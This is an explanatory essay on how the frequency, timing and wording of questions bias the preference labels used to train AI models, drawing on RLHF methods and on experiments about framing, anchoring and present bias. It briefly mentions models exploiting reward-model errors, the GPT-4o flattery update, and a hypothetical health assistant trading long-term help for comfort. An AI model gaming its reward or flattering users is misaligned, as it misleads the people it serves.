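# How the frequency and framing of questions change the preferences people report to AI systems

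## How AI systems ask for preferences, and three ways the answers can go wrong

Preference elicitation is any way of getting people to state or show what they prefer, such as a rating, a choice between two options or a thumbs-up. Survey researchers and economists have practised it for decades. Companies that build AI assistants now do it on a very large scale and train their systems on the results, because people can recognise a helpful or tactful response but nobody can write down a formula for one. People's judgments vary with how often they are asked, how much work answering takes, when the question comes and how it is worded. If quick, constant questions bring out worse answers than slow, occasional ones, a system trained on answers to the quick questions will learn the wrong things.

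Suppose one person judges the same AI answer three times. Ana asks an assistant to look over an angry email she has drafted to her manager about a missed promotion. The assistant praises the draft, fixes two commas and wishes her luck, and she presses thumbs up rather than thumbs down. Ana also does paid labelling work, where she sees the same reply beside another that advises the writer to wait a day and cut the second paragraph. Her instructions ask which reply is more helpful, and she picks the second by a small margin. A week after the chat, a survey asks her how useful the advice was, all things considered, from 0 to 100. By then she has sent the email and it has gone badly, and she enters 35.

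All three answers may be honest, and a model would learn something different from each. The questions that produced them also differ in four ways at once.

| | Thumb after the chat | Paid comparison | Question a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | after any reply | many in one working session | once |
| Effort per answer | one tap | reading two replies against instructions | recalling the episode and weighing it |
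| Timing | seconds after the reply | outside the situation altogether | after the outcome |
| Wording | good or bad | which is more helpful | how useful, all things considered |

A designer can change any one of these four on its own. The thumb icons could appear only after every tenth reply, or the labelling screen could require a written reason for each choice. "Wording" here covers framing in general, including the response format, the order of the options and the surrounding context, as long as what is at stake stays the same. Real products mostly change all four together. Thumbs are frequent and immediate, take little effort, and have their own wording, so we can't tell which of the four produced a gap between thumbs and weekly surveys.

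### From answers to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model that has already learned from a huge body of text first imitates good answers written by people, and is then trained on people's preferences between answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reason for the switch is practical, since comparing two candidate answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

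Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes collecting comparisons and ratings, or labels, from thumb icons in public products, pairs of replies shown side by side to ordinary users, and professional labellers working under contract. A smaller contract costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks of weekly deliveries, and the buyer expects to discard a good part of the early batches. The side-by-side pairs can be hard to judge. ChatGPT once showed Lambert two replies with nearly the same content, so choosing either would have carried little information. Thumb ratings can also give companies the conversation being rated. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* tells users that if they give feedback, the entire conversation may be used for training, even if they have otherwise opted out. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to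 five years when a user gives a thumb rating, and may also train on it.

The next step turns labels into scores. A reward model is a second network, usually a language model whose final layer now puts out a single number, r, for each answer to a given prompt. To connect scores with choices, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every option a positive strength p and assumes that A beats B with probability pA/(pA + pB). Writing each strength as exp(r) and dividing top and bottom by exp(rA) gives the form that RLHF uses:

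P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose reply A scores 1.5 and reply B scores 0.5. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same 73%, since only the gap matters. Training uses the formula in reverse, to find scores from people's choices. For each label, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice, which here is about 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Over many labels, the total penalty is smallest when the scores reproduce the observed shares, so if 73 labels in 100 favour A, the gap settles near 1. The gap would be the same whether 73 people were sure of A and 27 sure of B, or everyone was wavering. Lambert, in *IFT, Reward Models, & Rejection Sampling*, calls the formula "a useful approximation,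 not a law of nature."

The formula shows that different faults in the labels have different effects. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that multiplies the gap by β, a number representing the labeller's reliability. With β at 0.5, the share choosing reply A falls from 73% to 62%. Carelessness of this kind weakens the preference for A but doesn't reverse it, so more labels will recover the correct order. If reliability is unchanged but something about the screen pushes people towards B by 1.5 points on the same scale, the gap becomes −0.5 and only 38% choose A. More labels then make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order. A wording that makes people equally generous to both replies has no effect on a comparison, though it would still distort separate ratings.

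This step discards much of the detail that careful labellers provide. Anthropic's early interface offered eight grades of preference with no tie, but Lambert notes that these were reduced to which response won before the reward model was trained. Meta did use the strength of preference for Llama 2, by requiring a larger score gap where labellers felt strongly, but dropped this for Llama 3 because the gains diminished at scale.

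In the last step, optimisation, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A penalty for moving too far from the earlier model limits this shift, because a heavily optimised model can learn to exploit errors in the reward model and score higher without giving people better answers. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model from the labels themselves. This method uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it is also vulnerable to one-sided errors in the labels.

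### Noise, sway and present bias

Noise is variation with no consistent direction, as when a person rates the same reply 40 today and 70 tomorrow for no lasting reason. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from PRISM, a public dataset of rated conversations with AI models. One annotator saw the same exchange three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. In that exchange, the user wrote "Hello" and the AI offered to help.

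People are being swayed when their answers move in a predictable direction because of something irrelevant, such as the phrasing or the order of the options. In a second dataset, where people judged how harmful various requests were, Ghafouri and colleagues found someone who gave 100 to one request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language. They reasonably attribute the difference to the surface wording, but one pair of ratings from one person could also be a slip. To establish sway, a researcher has to show that one wording repeatedly draws higher ratings than the other.

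Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now, so that people choose differently for today than they would for a later day. With AI answers, it would lead people to reward how a reply feels and discount what it will do for them. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could learn to comfort patients in the moment at the expense of what helps them over time, but they did not measure this. Flattery is a more common example, and the best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

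Ana's change from a thumbs-up to 35 out of 100 is not enough on its own to show present bias, because she learned during the week how her manager reacted. Had she known that on the first day, she might have given a thumbs-down then. A clean test would keep her information fixed and change only when she is asked, or at least separate the effect of new information from the effect of timing.

Frequency may affect more than noise, wording more than sway, and timing more than present bias. A hurried person, for example, may rely more on whatever the screen makes prominent, in which case low effort would increase sway as well as noise.

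### A simple measurement model

A small model makes it possible to say what asking more often can and cannot repair. Suppose that every rating is a sum of four parts:

answer = settled valuation + framing shift + passing state + slip

The settled valuation is what the person thinks of the AI's answer, apart from any temporary or irrelevant influences. The framing shift, f, is the effect of how the question is asked, and it stays the same as long as the question does. The passing state is anything particular to the occasion, such as a bad night's sleep or a good mood after lunch, that affects every rating given on that occasion. The slip is the remaining variation, from things like a mis-tap, a skipped sentence, or an arbitrary choice between 60 and 70.

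Psychologists have long used sums like this. *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory* (Nacke and Mayer, 2025) splits each answer into a stable trait, a deviation specific to the occasion and a measurement error, and applies the split to people who answer prompts during their workdays. *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* (Tinhof and Mayer, 2025) adds a term for the effects of the measurement method, such as shifts between positively and negatively framed items.

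Let a person give n ratings, spread evenly over d occasions, and let the designer take the average. The framing shift is in every rating, so averaging does nothing to it. The passing states have a mean of zero and a standard deviation σs, and there are d of them, so their average has a variance of σs²/d. The slips, with standard deviation σe, leave σe²/n. If the parts are independent of each other, the cross terms vanish and

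mean squared error = f² + σs²/d + σe²/n

This is a version of the general rule that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman summarizes it in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. Kahneman mostly had in mind the scatter between different judges of one case, but the algebra is the same for the scatter within one person described here. In the terms of *The total survey error framework*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, f is bias, or systematic error, and the other two terms are variance, or random error.

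The table illustrates how the terms trade off, using invented values of 5 for f, 10 for σs and 20 for σe on a 100-point scale. The typical error in the last column is the square root of the total.

| Ratings | Occasions | Framing | State | Slip | Total | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 100 | 400 | 525 | 22.9 |
| 20 | 1 | 25 | 100 | 20 | 145 | 12.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 25 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 7.1 |

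Taking twenty ratings in one sitting nearly halves the error, but the respondent's mood in that sitting affects them all. Spreading the twenty ratings over twenty occasions removes most of the effect of mood too. Adding more ratings then helps only slowly. A hundred ratings on a hundred occasions bring the error to 5.5, and no number of ratings will bring it below 5, because asking more often reduces noise but not a constant framing shift. A designer who keeps to twenty ratings and finds a question with half the framing shift can reduce the error to 5.6, almost the same gain without adding prompts.

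The same arithmetic can justify low-effort questions. If haste doubles the size of the slips, a designer needs four times as many ratings to make up for it, so slips affect the average of twenty hasty ratings as much as the average of five careful ones. A tap may well take a user less than a quarter of the effort of a considered answer, in which case taps are the better choice. This holds only if haste affects nothing except the slips. If it also makes people easier to sway, f grows, and collecting more taps does not reduce it.

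People also skip prompts, so d depends on the respondents as well as the designer. In the data that Nacke and Mayer use as their example, 114 working adults could answer on 20 occasions and answered on an average of 11.46. With eleven answers instead of the table's twenty, the error rises from 7.1 to 8.4. Nearby occasions also aren't really independent. A bad mood can last from morning until evening, and several prompts during that time then work more like one occasion.

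When a product always asks in the first seconds after a reply, present bias adds a constant error, as framing does. Passing states average to zero, but this bias does not, because the product always catches people in the same sort of moment. If the pleasure of a pleasant reply adds 10 points every time, the constant error rises from the 5 points due to framing to 15, and the minimum error rises with it. Only a question asked at some other time would expose this.

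Slips may not average to zero either. Among people judging harmful requests, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Part of this gap could come from the scale. When a request deserves 95, a slip can raise the rating by at most 5 points but lower it by up to 95, so carelessness alone would lower the average. Whatever the cause, including inattentive people in the average would make the requests look less harmful than attentive people think they are.

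### Whether there is a settled valuation to find

The model assumes that Ana has a settled view of the reply, which the other three terms then obscure. RLHF makes much the same assumption. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, it assumes that each person holds a preference about the response, that the task captures that preference, and that combining many labels recovers the signal when people disagree. Under some theories, the first assumption is wrong because people often construct a preference when they are asked. Lambert is nearly as sceptical in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture to accompany the textbook, arguing that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing.

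Repeating a question in the same wording cannot separate a person's valuation from the shift caused by framing, because researchers observe only the sum of the two. Nacke and Mayer define the stable trait as the person's expected answer, so a constant effect of the wording would become part of the trait. For a similar reason, Tinhof and Mayer's full model requires at least two measurement methods, and even then it expresses one method's effect relative to a reference method that the researcher chose. Two wordings can show that framing matters, but not which wording is neutral.

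Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein saw the same difficulty in their book *Noise*. A discussion of the book on Scalar, an academic publishing platform, quotes their caution that the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments," since error presupposes a true value. The sums above can still work if a designer openly names a benchmark, such as a person's average answer over a range of fair wordings and ordinary days, or their verdict after living with the result for a week. The framing shift is then a departure from that benchmark. For Ana the two benchmarks could easily differ, and more ratings from her would not decide which one an assistant should aim for.

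## Laboratory experiments on wording, response format and anchors

Economists long assumed that people have preferences before anyone asks, and that a choice or a stated price reveals them. If so, people should report the same preferences under equivalent descriptions of the options (description invariance) and equivalent ways of asking (procedure invariance). In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) reviewed more than two decades of experiments in which people violated both requirements, and concluded that people often construct a preference while they answer.

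Slovic opens with a story that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler told about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them." The first umpire's view matches a model in which every rating is a settled valuation plus some error, while the third's matches the theory of constructed preference.

Constructed answers need not be random. Slovic draws on John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, who describe an "adaptive decision maker" whose way of deciding depends on the task. People may start from a number in view and adjust it, or go by the attribute that matters most to them. Time pressure and response format affect which they do. If so, a change of format should push many people the same way, producing sway rather than noise. Lichtenstein and Slovic's 2006 volume, also titled *The Construction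 of Preference*, adds that the cues people rely on sometimes mislead them. Slovic limits the theory to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs or surgical treatments.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

The founding experiments used pairs of gambles with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, a safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while a long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) expected people choosing between the two bets to rely mostly on the odds. They expected people pricing a bet to start from the prize, which is already in dollars, and adjust downward too little.

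In the first experiment, 173 male students chose a bet from each pair, did other work for about an hour, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it. Of these students, 127 set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Over six pairs, the answers divided like this:

| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
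|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Careless slips produce contradictions too, so Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether slips alone could account for the table. Suppose the safe bet is truly the better one for a share p of the answers, and that choices and prices each go wrong at some fixed rate of their own. Label the four cells a, b, c and d, reading across. The two error rates then cancel, leaving

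p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The left side is at most 0.25, which it reaches when p is one half. The table gives about 0.29, so no value of p fits. The other two experiments also gave values above 0.25, and a significance test rejected the slips-only account in all three.

The second experiment asked for buying prices, which tend to be lower than selling prices. The share of safe-bet choices with a contradictory price fell from 83% to 51%. In the third, 14 students received long individual instructions, played the bets for money on a roulette wheel and answered everything three times. Before each final answer, the experimenter reminded them of their first two and invited them to reconsider, but 56% of safe-bet choices still had a contradictory price.

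Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with a student who chose a safe bet over a long shot all three times he was asked. He priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. His answers were fairly steady within each format, but the two formats gave opposite rankings. Someone could exploit him by selling him the long shot for 550 points, swapping it for the safe bet he prefers, and buying that back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer without having played either bet. When Lichtenstein and Slovic pointed out such contradictions to eleven students, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing how the trades would work, and two refused to change anything.

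Slovic recounts that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit this result and listed thirteen possible objections, including that the original experimenters were psychologists. They added incentives, controlled for the order of the tasks and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later found that nearly two-thirds of the reversals came from people overpricing the long shot, and only 10% from circular choices (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). If a person prices the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $3.50, a researcher can offer them a choice between each bet and $4. Someone who takes the $4 over the bet they priced at $5 has overpriced it, judged by their own choices. When the prizes were items such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which don't translate directly into a price, reversals fell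 from 41% to 24%.

The same researchers found a reversal that didn't involve gambling. They offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. In a direct choice, 74% took the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher immediate cash value on the later one. This isn't present bias, because both payments lie in the future. But a researcher who compared a quick choice now with a careful valuation next week could easily mistake a change of format for a change in patience.

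When choosing between options, people also seem to give extra weight to whatever they regard as most important. In another experiment that Slovic reviews, 67% of respondents chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life over a cheaper one that saved fewer. Other respondents saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make them equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. One explanation is that "it saves more lives" is an easy reason to give for a choice, whereas filling in a number forces people to trade lives against money. A labeller who picks the better of two AI replies is also making a choice, and might favour the more accurate one more strongly than separate scores would suggest.

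### Lives saved and lives lost

Wording can reverse a majority even when the response format stays the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 chose between the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In the first group, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% in the second.

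Risk aversion is a preference for a sure outcome over a gamble with an equal or better average. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) give the example of taking $800 over an 85% chance of $1,000, which is worth $850 on average. They explain the disease problem with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Square roots can illustrate this pattern. Saving 200 lives for certain is then worth √200, or about 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2. When the outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths count as a loss of √400, or 20, while a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts as a loss of two-thirds of √600, or about 16.3. The same curve therefore makes people cautious when the wording describes lives saved and willing to gamble when it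 describes lives lost.

The groups were students filling in short questionnaires in class, so a gap of 50 points may not be typical. But Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They also found framing effects when one participant in ten played for real money. In one version of a gamble, people had a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, and chose in advance between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45 at that stage. The $30 was chosen by 74% of them. Another group was offered the same odds in a single step, a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, and only 42% chose the $30. Calling the $30 "sure" appears to have made it more attractive, even though people would probably not reach the second stage.

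### Arbitrary starting points and orderly answers

In the gambling experiments, people's prices contradict their choices, so a careful researcher would notice that something was wrong. By contrast, *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reported answers that look sensible until someone compares groups.

In one experiment, 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, students said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then gave the most they would pay. A random device could turn either answer into a real purchase. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. The digits acted as an anchor, which is a number that people have just considered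 and that pulls their own answer towards it. Although the amounts students offered were largely arbitrary, their rankings were orderly, and more than 95% valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

People partly remember what keyboards sell for, so the next experiments used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. Ariely and colleagues played it to 132 people and asked most of them whether they would hear it again for a set amount, either 10 cents or 50 cents. Everyone then gave the lowest payment they would accept for various lengths of noise. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group about 40. People who saw no anchor asked for 44 cents, not significantly different from the 10-cent group, so only the high anchor clearly changed the answers. All groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, but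 the two anchored groups did not converge over nine rounds, even though participants kept hearing the noise.

A later experiment pitted early anchors against recent ones. It used three different noises, each with its own anchor question, and 44 students met the anchors in either rising or falling order. Their average demands were as follows:

| Order of anchors | First noise | Second noise | Third noise |
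|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, 90 cents | 33.5 cents | 43.5 cents | 45.3 cents |
| 90, 50, 10 cents | 72.8 cents | 63.2 cents | 63.1 cents |

By the third noise, both groups had seen the same three numbers. The group that had just considered 10 cents still asked for more money than the group that had just considered 90, because its first number had been high. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable values, choose one when a question forces them to, and then use that answer as a precedent. For example, someone who has agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary wine will pay at least that for a rare one, whatever led to the first decision.

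This creates a problem for anyone who treats consistent answers as evidence of a real preference. Let V be the variance between people's settled valuations, A the variance of arbitrary starting points that people carry from one answer to the next, and E the variance of slips. If these are independent, the correlation between two rounds of answers is

(V + A) / (V + A + E)

If random error has a variance (E) of 100, two different cases produce the same correlation of 0.75 between repeated answers. In the first, settled valuations have a variance (V) of 300 and anchors have a variance (A) of zero. In the second, V is zero and A is 300, so the correlation is just as high although nobody had a preference to begin with. Asking a third and a fourth time cannot distinguish the two cases. Randomly giving people different starting points can, because the groups' answers would converge again if people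 had settled valuations.

Agreement between people can mislead in the same way. Ariely and colleagues ran auctions in groups of six to eight, where everyone had seen the same anchor and could see the group's bids on a board. Bids within each group drew closer together over nine rounds, but groups given a high anchor kept bidding well above groups given a low one. Paid labellers who study the same worked examples might also converge on a level of generosity set by the examples.

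Asking people to compare options offers some protection against anchors, because an anchor that raises both scores equally doesn't change which is higher. In the noise experiments, the anchor did not detectably change where people ranked the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus, although a small effect could have gone undetected with 90 students. But comparison also changes which attributes count. Ariely and colleagues cite a study of two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a drink-driving conviction. People who saw them side by side preferred the second, while those who judged them separately preferred the first, perhaps because it is hard to say whether 1,000 jobs is a lot.

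### Anchoring in larger bodies of evidence

Anchoring effects are large on average but vary widely between studies. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (2026) combines 2,601 estimates from the literature and finds an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person given a high anchor answers with a higher number than about 79% of people given a low one. The effect remains large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. But nearly 94% of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case. Effects shrink or vanish when the anchor is a random number or comes from a different dimension, and when participants have a financial incentive.

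The keyboard experiment, which used social security numbers and real purchases, comes close to meeting those conditions. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, note that a large multi-laboratory replication confirmed anchoring in classic tasks that ask for facts, such as the number of African countries in the United Nations, but that results for preferences have been inconsistent. Maniadis, in *Anchoring in economics*, reports a moderate overall effect across 53 studies of what people would pay or accept, smaller than in the early reports. A threefold difference in the price of a keyboard is therefore probably not typical.

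Anchors do change how much people actually pay, though. *Anchoring in Payment* covers 16 field studies with 21,997 people in shops and other settings where customers choose what to pay. Low anchors affected payments more than high ones. The effect depended less on the dollar difference between two anchors than on how many customers would normally pay an amount between them. Several refinements expected from earlier research to strengthen the effect, including very precise numbers, made no difference.

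### Forcing a choice about self-driving cars

The Moral Machine, a website that Awad and colleagues described in 2018, introduced the problem of response format to machine ethics. It showed visitors pairs of unavoidable accidents and asked which group a self-driving car should spare. Each scenario mixed several attributes, such as the age, sex and number of the victims, and the researchers estimated the weight of each from millions of choices. They reported that people wanted cars to favour the young over the old and, more weakly, women over men.

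Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that visitors to the Moral Machine website could not say that a car should ignore attributes such as gender. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain separate questions about each attribute. About half had to pick a group to save, and the rest could also ask the car to treat both groups equally. Among those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those given the third option wanted equal treatment.

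These two figures are compatible, because a person can want cars to ignore sex altogether and still give an answer when required to. A forced answer doesn't show that people want it as a policy, though it is easy to misread that way when the data contain only forced answers. Developers run a similar risk when they collect comparisons between AI replies without allowing ties, since a person who thinks the difference shouldn't matter still has to record a preference.

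In a reply in the same journal, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the first two options in Bigman and Gray's question involved killing someone, while the third referred only to treating lives equally. They suggested "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" as an equally accurate wording. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection with a second study, in which the third option described the car as deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. In that study, 92.6% of participants still chose equal treatment for sex and 84.7% for social status. But according to Awad and colleagues, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

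Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from a third format. After 13 decisions, visitors could adjust a slider for each attribute, and could put it in the middle to treat both sides alike. Among 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, most of the earlier results held up, including a clear preference for saving the young. Only the preference for people of high social status disappeared. However, each slider started at the website's estimate of that visitor's preference rather than in the middle, so the starting position could have acted as an anchor. The formats still gave different results on age, because about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted children and elderly people treated equally.

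In later work, Paulo and Bigman argue that people can understand even treating people "equally" in several ways, and they propose impartiality as a better concept. For example, a car that tosses a coin between one pedestrian and five treats the two groups equally, while a car that always saves the five, regardless of who they are, treats each person equally.

### When a shift is a reasonable reading of the question

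It can be reasonable to respond to wording, because two logically equivalent wordings can carry different information about the speaker. People usually have reasons for phrasing a question as they do, and listeners can fairly draw conclusions from the phrasing. If a surgeon mentions the 90 patients in 100 who survive an operation rather than the 10 who die, a patient may fairly suspect that the surgeon thinks the odds are good.

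The disease problem is open to this objection. In the first version, the sure programme will save 200 people, and the question doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will live. In the second version, 400 people will die under the sure programme, which a reader could take to mean at least 400. On these readings, the sure programme is better in the first version than in the second, so people who switch are not being inconsistent. The gambles state both of their outcomes, so they don't have this ambiguity. The original experiment doesn't show how much of the 50-point gap comes from such readings. A version that stated all the outcomes of every programme would be a fairer test.

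Anchors can also carry information. A shop that asks whether you would pay $200 for a coat has given you a hint about what coats like that cost. Maniadis's finding that non-random anchors have larger effects fits this explanation, as does the weak effect of random numbers in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*. Ariely and colleagues designed their experiments to guard against this possibility. Participants knew exactly what the noise sounded like, and in one experiment the anchor came from their own social security number, which carried no information about the noise. People with high numbers still asked for $5.76 on average, compared with $3.55 for people with low ones. The later experiment also counts against the information explanation, because the order of the three anchors still made a difference at the end, which it should not have if people were learning from the amounts.

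It is harder to excuse people on these grounds when they choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other, because the same person saw the same full descriptions in both formats. Lichtenstein and Slovic pressed eleven students on such contradictions, and nine changed an answer.

When a system learns from ratings, users' reasonable inferences can do as much damage as their errors. For example, if a rating form opens with the slider at 70, users may sensibly conclude that an ordinary reply deserves 70. The reward model then receives a rating that overstates what they think of the reply, with no record of why they gave it.

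### Stakes, expertise and firm views

Financial incentives alone do surprisingly little to reduce these effects. Preference reversals persisted when people played roulette for real money and, in work that Slovic reviews, when the stakes were higher and the cash lay on the desk. Ariely and colleagues increased both the noises and the payments tenfold, but the anchor still had an effect. The large reviews disagree about incentives. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* links them to smaller effects, while Maniadis found no discernible difference in studies of prices.

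Two studies in the 1990s finally eliminated preference reversals, using experimental markets that combined repetition with feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The noise auctions also involved repetition, but bidders never lost money for contradicting their own other valuations, and the anchor's effect persisted. People who rate AI replies do so repeatedly but are almost never penalized for inconsistency. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a reply they would have ranked last in a comparison will probably never notice the inconsistency.

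Evidence on whether expertise reduces these effects is mixed. Tversky and Kahneman found that physicians' choices changed with the wording of the disease problem, though the problem was only a few lines long and the disease was imaginary. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested their gambles in a Las Vegas casino, where 87% of those who chose the safe bet in a typical pair put a higher price on the long shot. By contrast, Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2017), in *It's education, not gender*, found that anchors had a larger effect on the wage demands of people with less education and less work experience. Such comparisons need some caution, because Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that researchers cannot yet reliably measure an individual's susceptibility.

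Firm prior views give the clearest protection against these effects. Ariely and colleagues propose that an anchor can move an answer only within the range of values a person finds acceptable. Someone who would pay between $5 and $30 for a bottle of wine can be talked into paying $25 but will refuse to pay $60, and someone whose range is $18 to $20 can barely be moved. The self-driving car studies fit this pattern. People strongly preferred saving more people over fewer in both the forced choices and the slider responses, and this was the only one of Bigman and Gray's eight questions where equal treatment was not the most common answer.

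## Laboratory experiments on choosing one at a time and reviewing results often

While the experiments on wording and anchors changed how researchers asked a question, a second group changes how soon the consequences arrive and how many decisions people make together. This second group bears most directly on whether frequent questions make preferences more present-biased, because a product that asks after every reply usually asks about a single thing happening now. Asking about the present, or about one thing at a time, could shift the answers regardless of how often the product asks.

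### How a preference flips as the consequences get closer

Standard economic theory allows for impatience but assumes it is steady, so each period of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the same number, δ. Someone who prefers 10 units of pleasure now to 15 next week must then also prefer 10 units in 25 weeks to 15 in 26. Crawford (2015) questions this assumption in the lecture slides *Present-Bias and Time-Inconsistency I*, noting that many people seem to prefer a pleasure today to the same pleasure tomorrow by at least 1%. A steady discounter with that preference would care almost nothing about next year, because 0.99³⁶⁵ is about 0.026.

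Quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds one more number, β, which is below 1 and applies equally to everything that isn't immediate:

value today = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the pleasure a person gets now, u₁ the pleasure one period later, and so on. δ is so close to 1 over a few days that we can leave it out.

Suppose a chocolate bar gives 6 units of pleasure when eaten, and an apple gives only 10 units of better health later. With β at 0.5, the chocolate is worth 6 on the day and the apple 5, so the person takes the chocolate. A week ahead, both benefits lie in the future, so the chocolate is worth 3 and the apple 5, and the same person asks for the apple. Their choice changes even though they learn nothing new about either snack during the week. With β at 0.9, however, the apple is worth 9 on the day and the person chooses it both times, so a mild present bias changes only close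 decisions.

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tried this with real snacks and 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. They asked each person to choose a free snack for delivery a week later, either fruit or something like a chocolate bar or crisps. When they came back at the promised time, they asked again and said that any snack was available. About half had chosen fruit a week ahead, but only about 17% took it on the day. (Crawford's slides have an "overwhelming majority" choosing the healthy snack in advance, which overstates it.) The experimenters also varied hunger, by making each visit either just after lunch or late in the afternoon:

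| When choosing ahead | When the snack arrived | Chose fruit a week ahead | Of those, switched on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 82% |
| Just fed | Hungry | 44% | 82% |
| Hungry | Just fed | 56% | 69% |
| Just fed | Just fed | 74% | 62% |

Only about five of the 101 people who had first chosen an unhealthy snack switched to fruit. Random slips would not produce such a one-sided pattern. A change in appetite can't explain it either, since people in the first and last rows switched even though they were about equally hungry on both occasions. The result can't come from frequent asking, because everyone answered just two questions, each about a single snack. The advance question always came first, and some people felt they ought to stick to their original choice until the experimenters told them they needn't. That pressure probably made the shift smaller.

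Asking people to choose a snack a week ahead didn't remove every temporary influence on their choice. Among people who would receive the snack just after lunch, 74% of those who had just eaten when they chose picked fruit, compared with 56% of those who were hungry when they chose. In the terms of the earlier measurement model, answers about next week can avoid present bias and still be affected by a temporary state, such as hunger, at the time of the question.

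Crawford summarises a study that varied craving and delay independently. Researchers asked 13 long-term heroin users in treatment for addiction what they would pay for an extra dose of a heroin substitute, to be given either that day or five days later. Some answered just after their regular dose and others two hours before it, when their craving was stronger.

| | Extra dose today | Extra dose in five days |
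|---|---|---|
| Asked just after the regular dose | $50 | $35 |
| Asked two hours before it | $75 | $60 |

Immediacy adds $15 whether or not people are craving, and craving adds $25 whether the choice is immediate or ahead of time. The sample is too small for the exact amounts to mean much. Crawford thinks $35 is probably the truest value because people gave it while calm and ahead of time, but adds that the observers, not the participants, decided what to call a bias.

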